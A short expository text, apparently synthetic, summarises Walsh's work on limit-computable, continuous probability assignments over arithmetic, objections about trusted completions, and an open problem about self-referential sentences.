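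No coherent P is computable, so Walsh settles for a limit-computable one. A simple choice is a weighted average of finitely many completions, like the one that Mercier and colleagues use for empirical claims. Walsh objects that a reasoner who uses such an average must explain how it singled out the set of all arithmetical truths as one of the completions or, if that set isn't among them, why anyone should trust the others. By Tarski's theorem, a limit-computable average can't include the set of truths, so the reasoner must explain why the other completions should be trusted.

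Walsh avoids singling out any completion by making P "continuous", which means that every completion has probability 0. Equivalently, for every ε > 0 there is a number m such that each way of assigning truth values to the first m sentences has probability below ε. He proves that a limit-computable P of this kind exists. This answers the worry about favoured completions, but leaves open why P should spread its probability in one way and not another. And any limit-computable P that is coherent over PA, continuous or not, must give some true universal claims probabilities near 0.

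Walsh leaves a further problem open. If P is definable in arithmetic and gives probability 1 only to consequences of some true axioms that the reasoner already accepts, then self-reference produces a sentence λ whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1 but rises to 1 given "λ has probability 0". Walsh suggests treating such sentences as exceptions to the rule that low probability is a bad reason for belief, but he would like to know how many there are.
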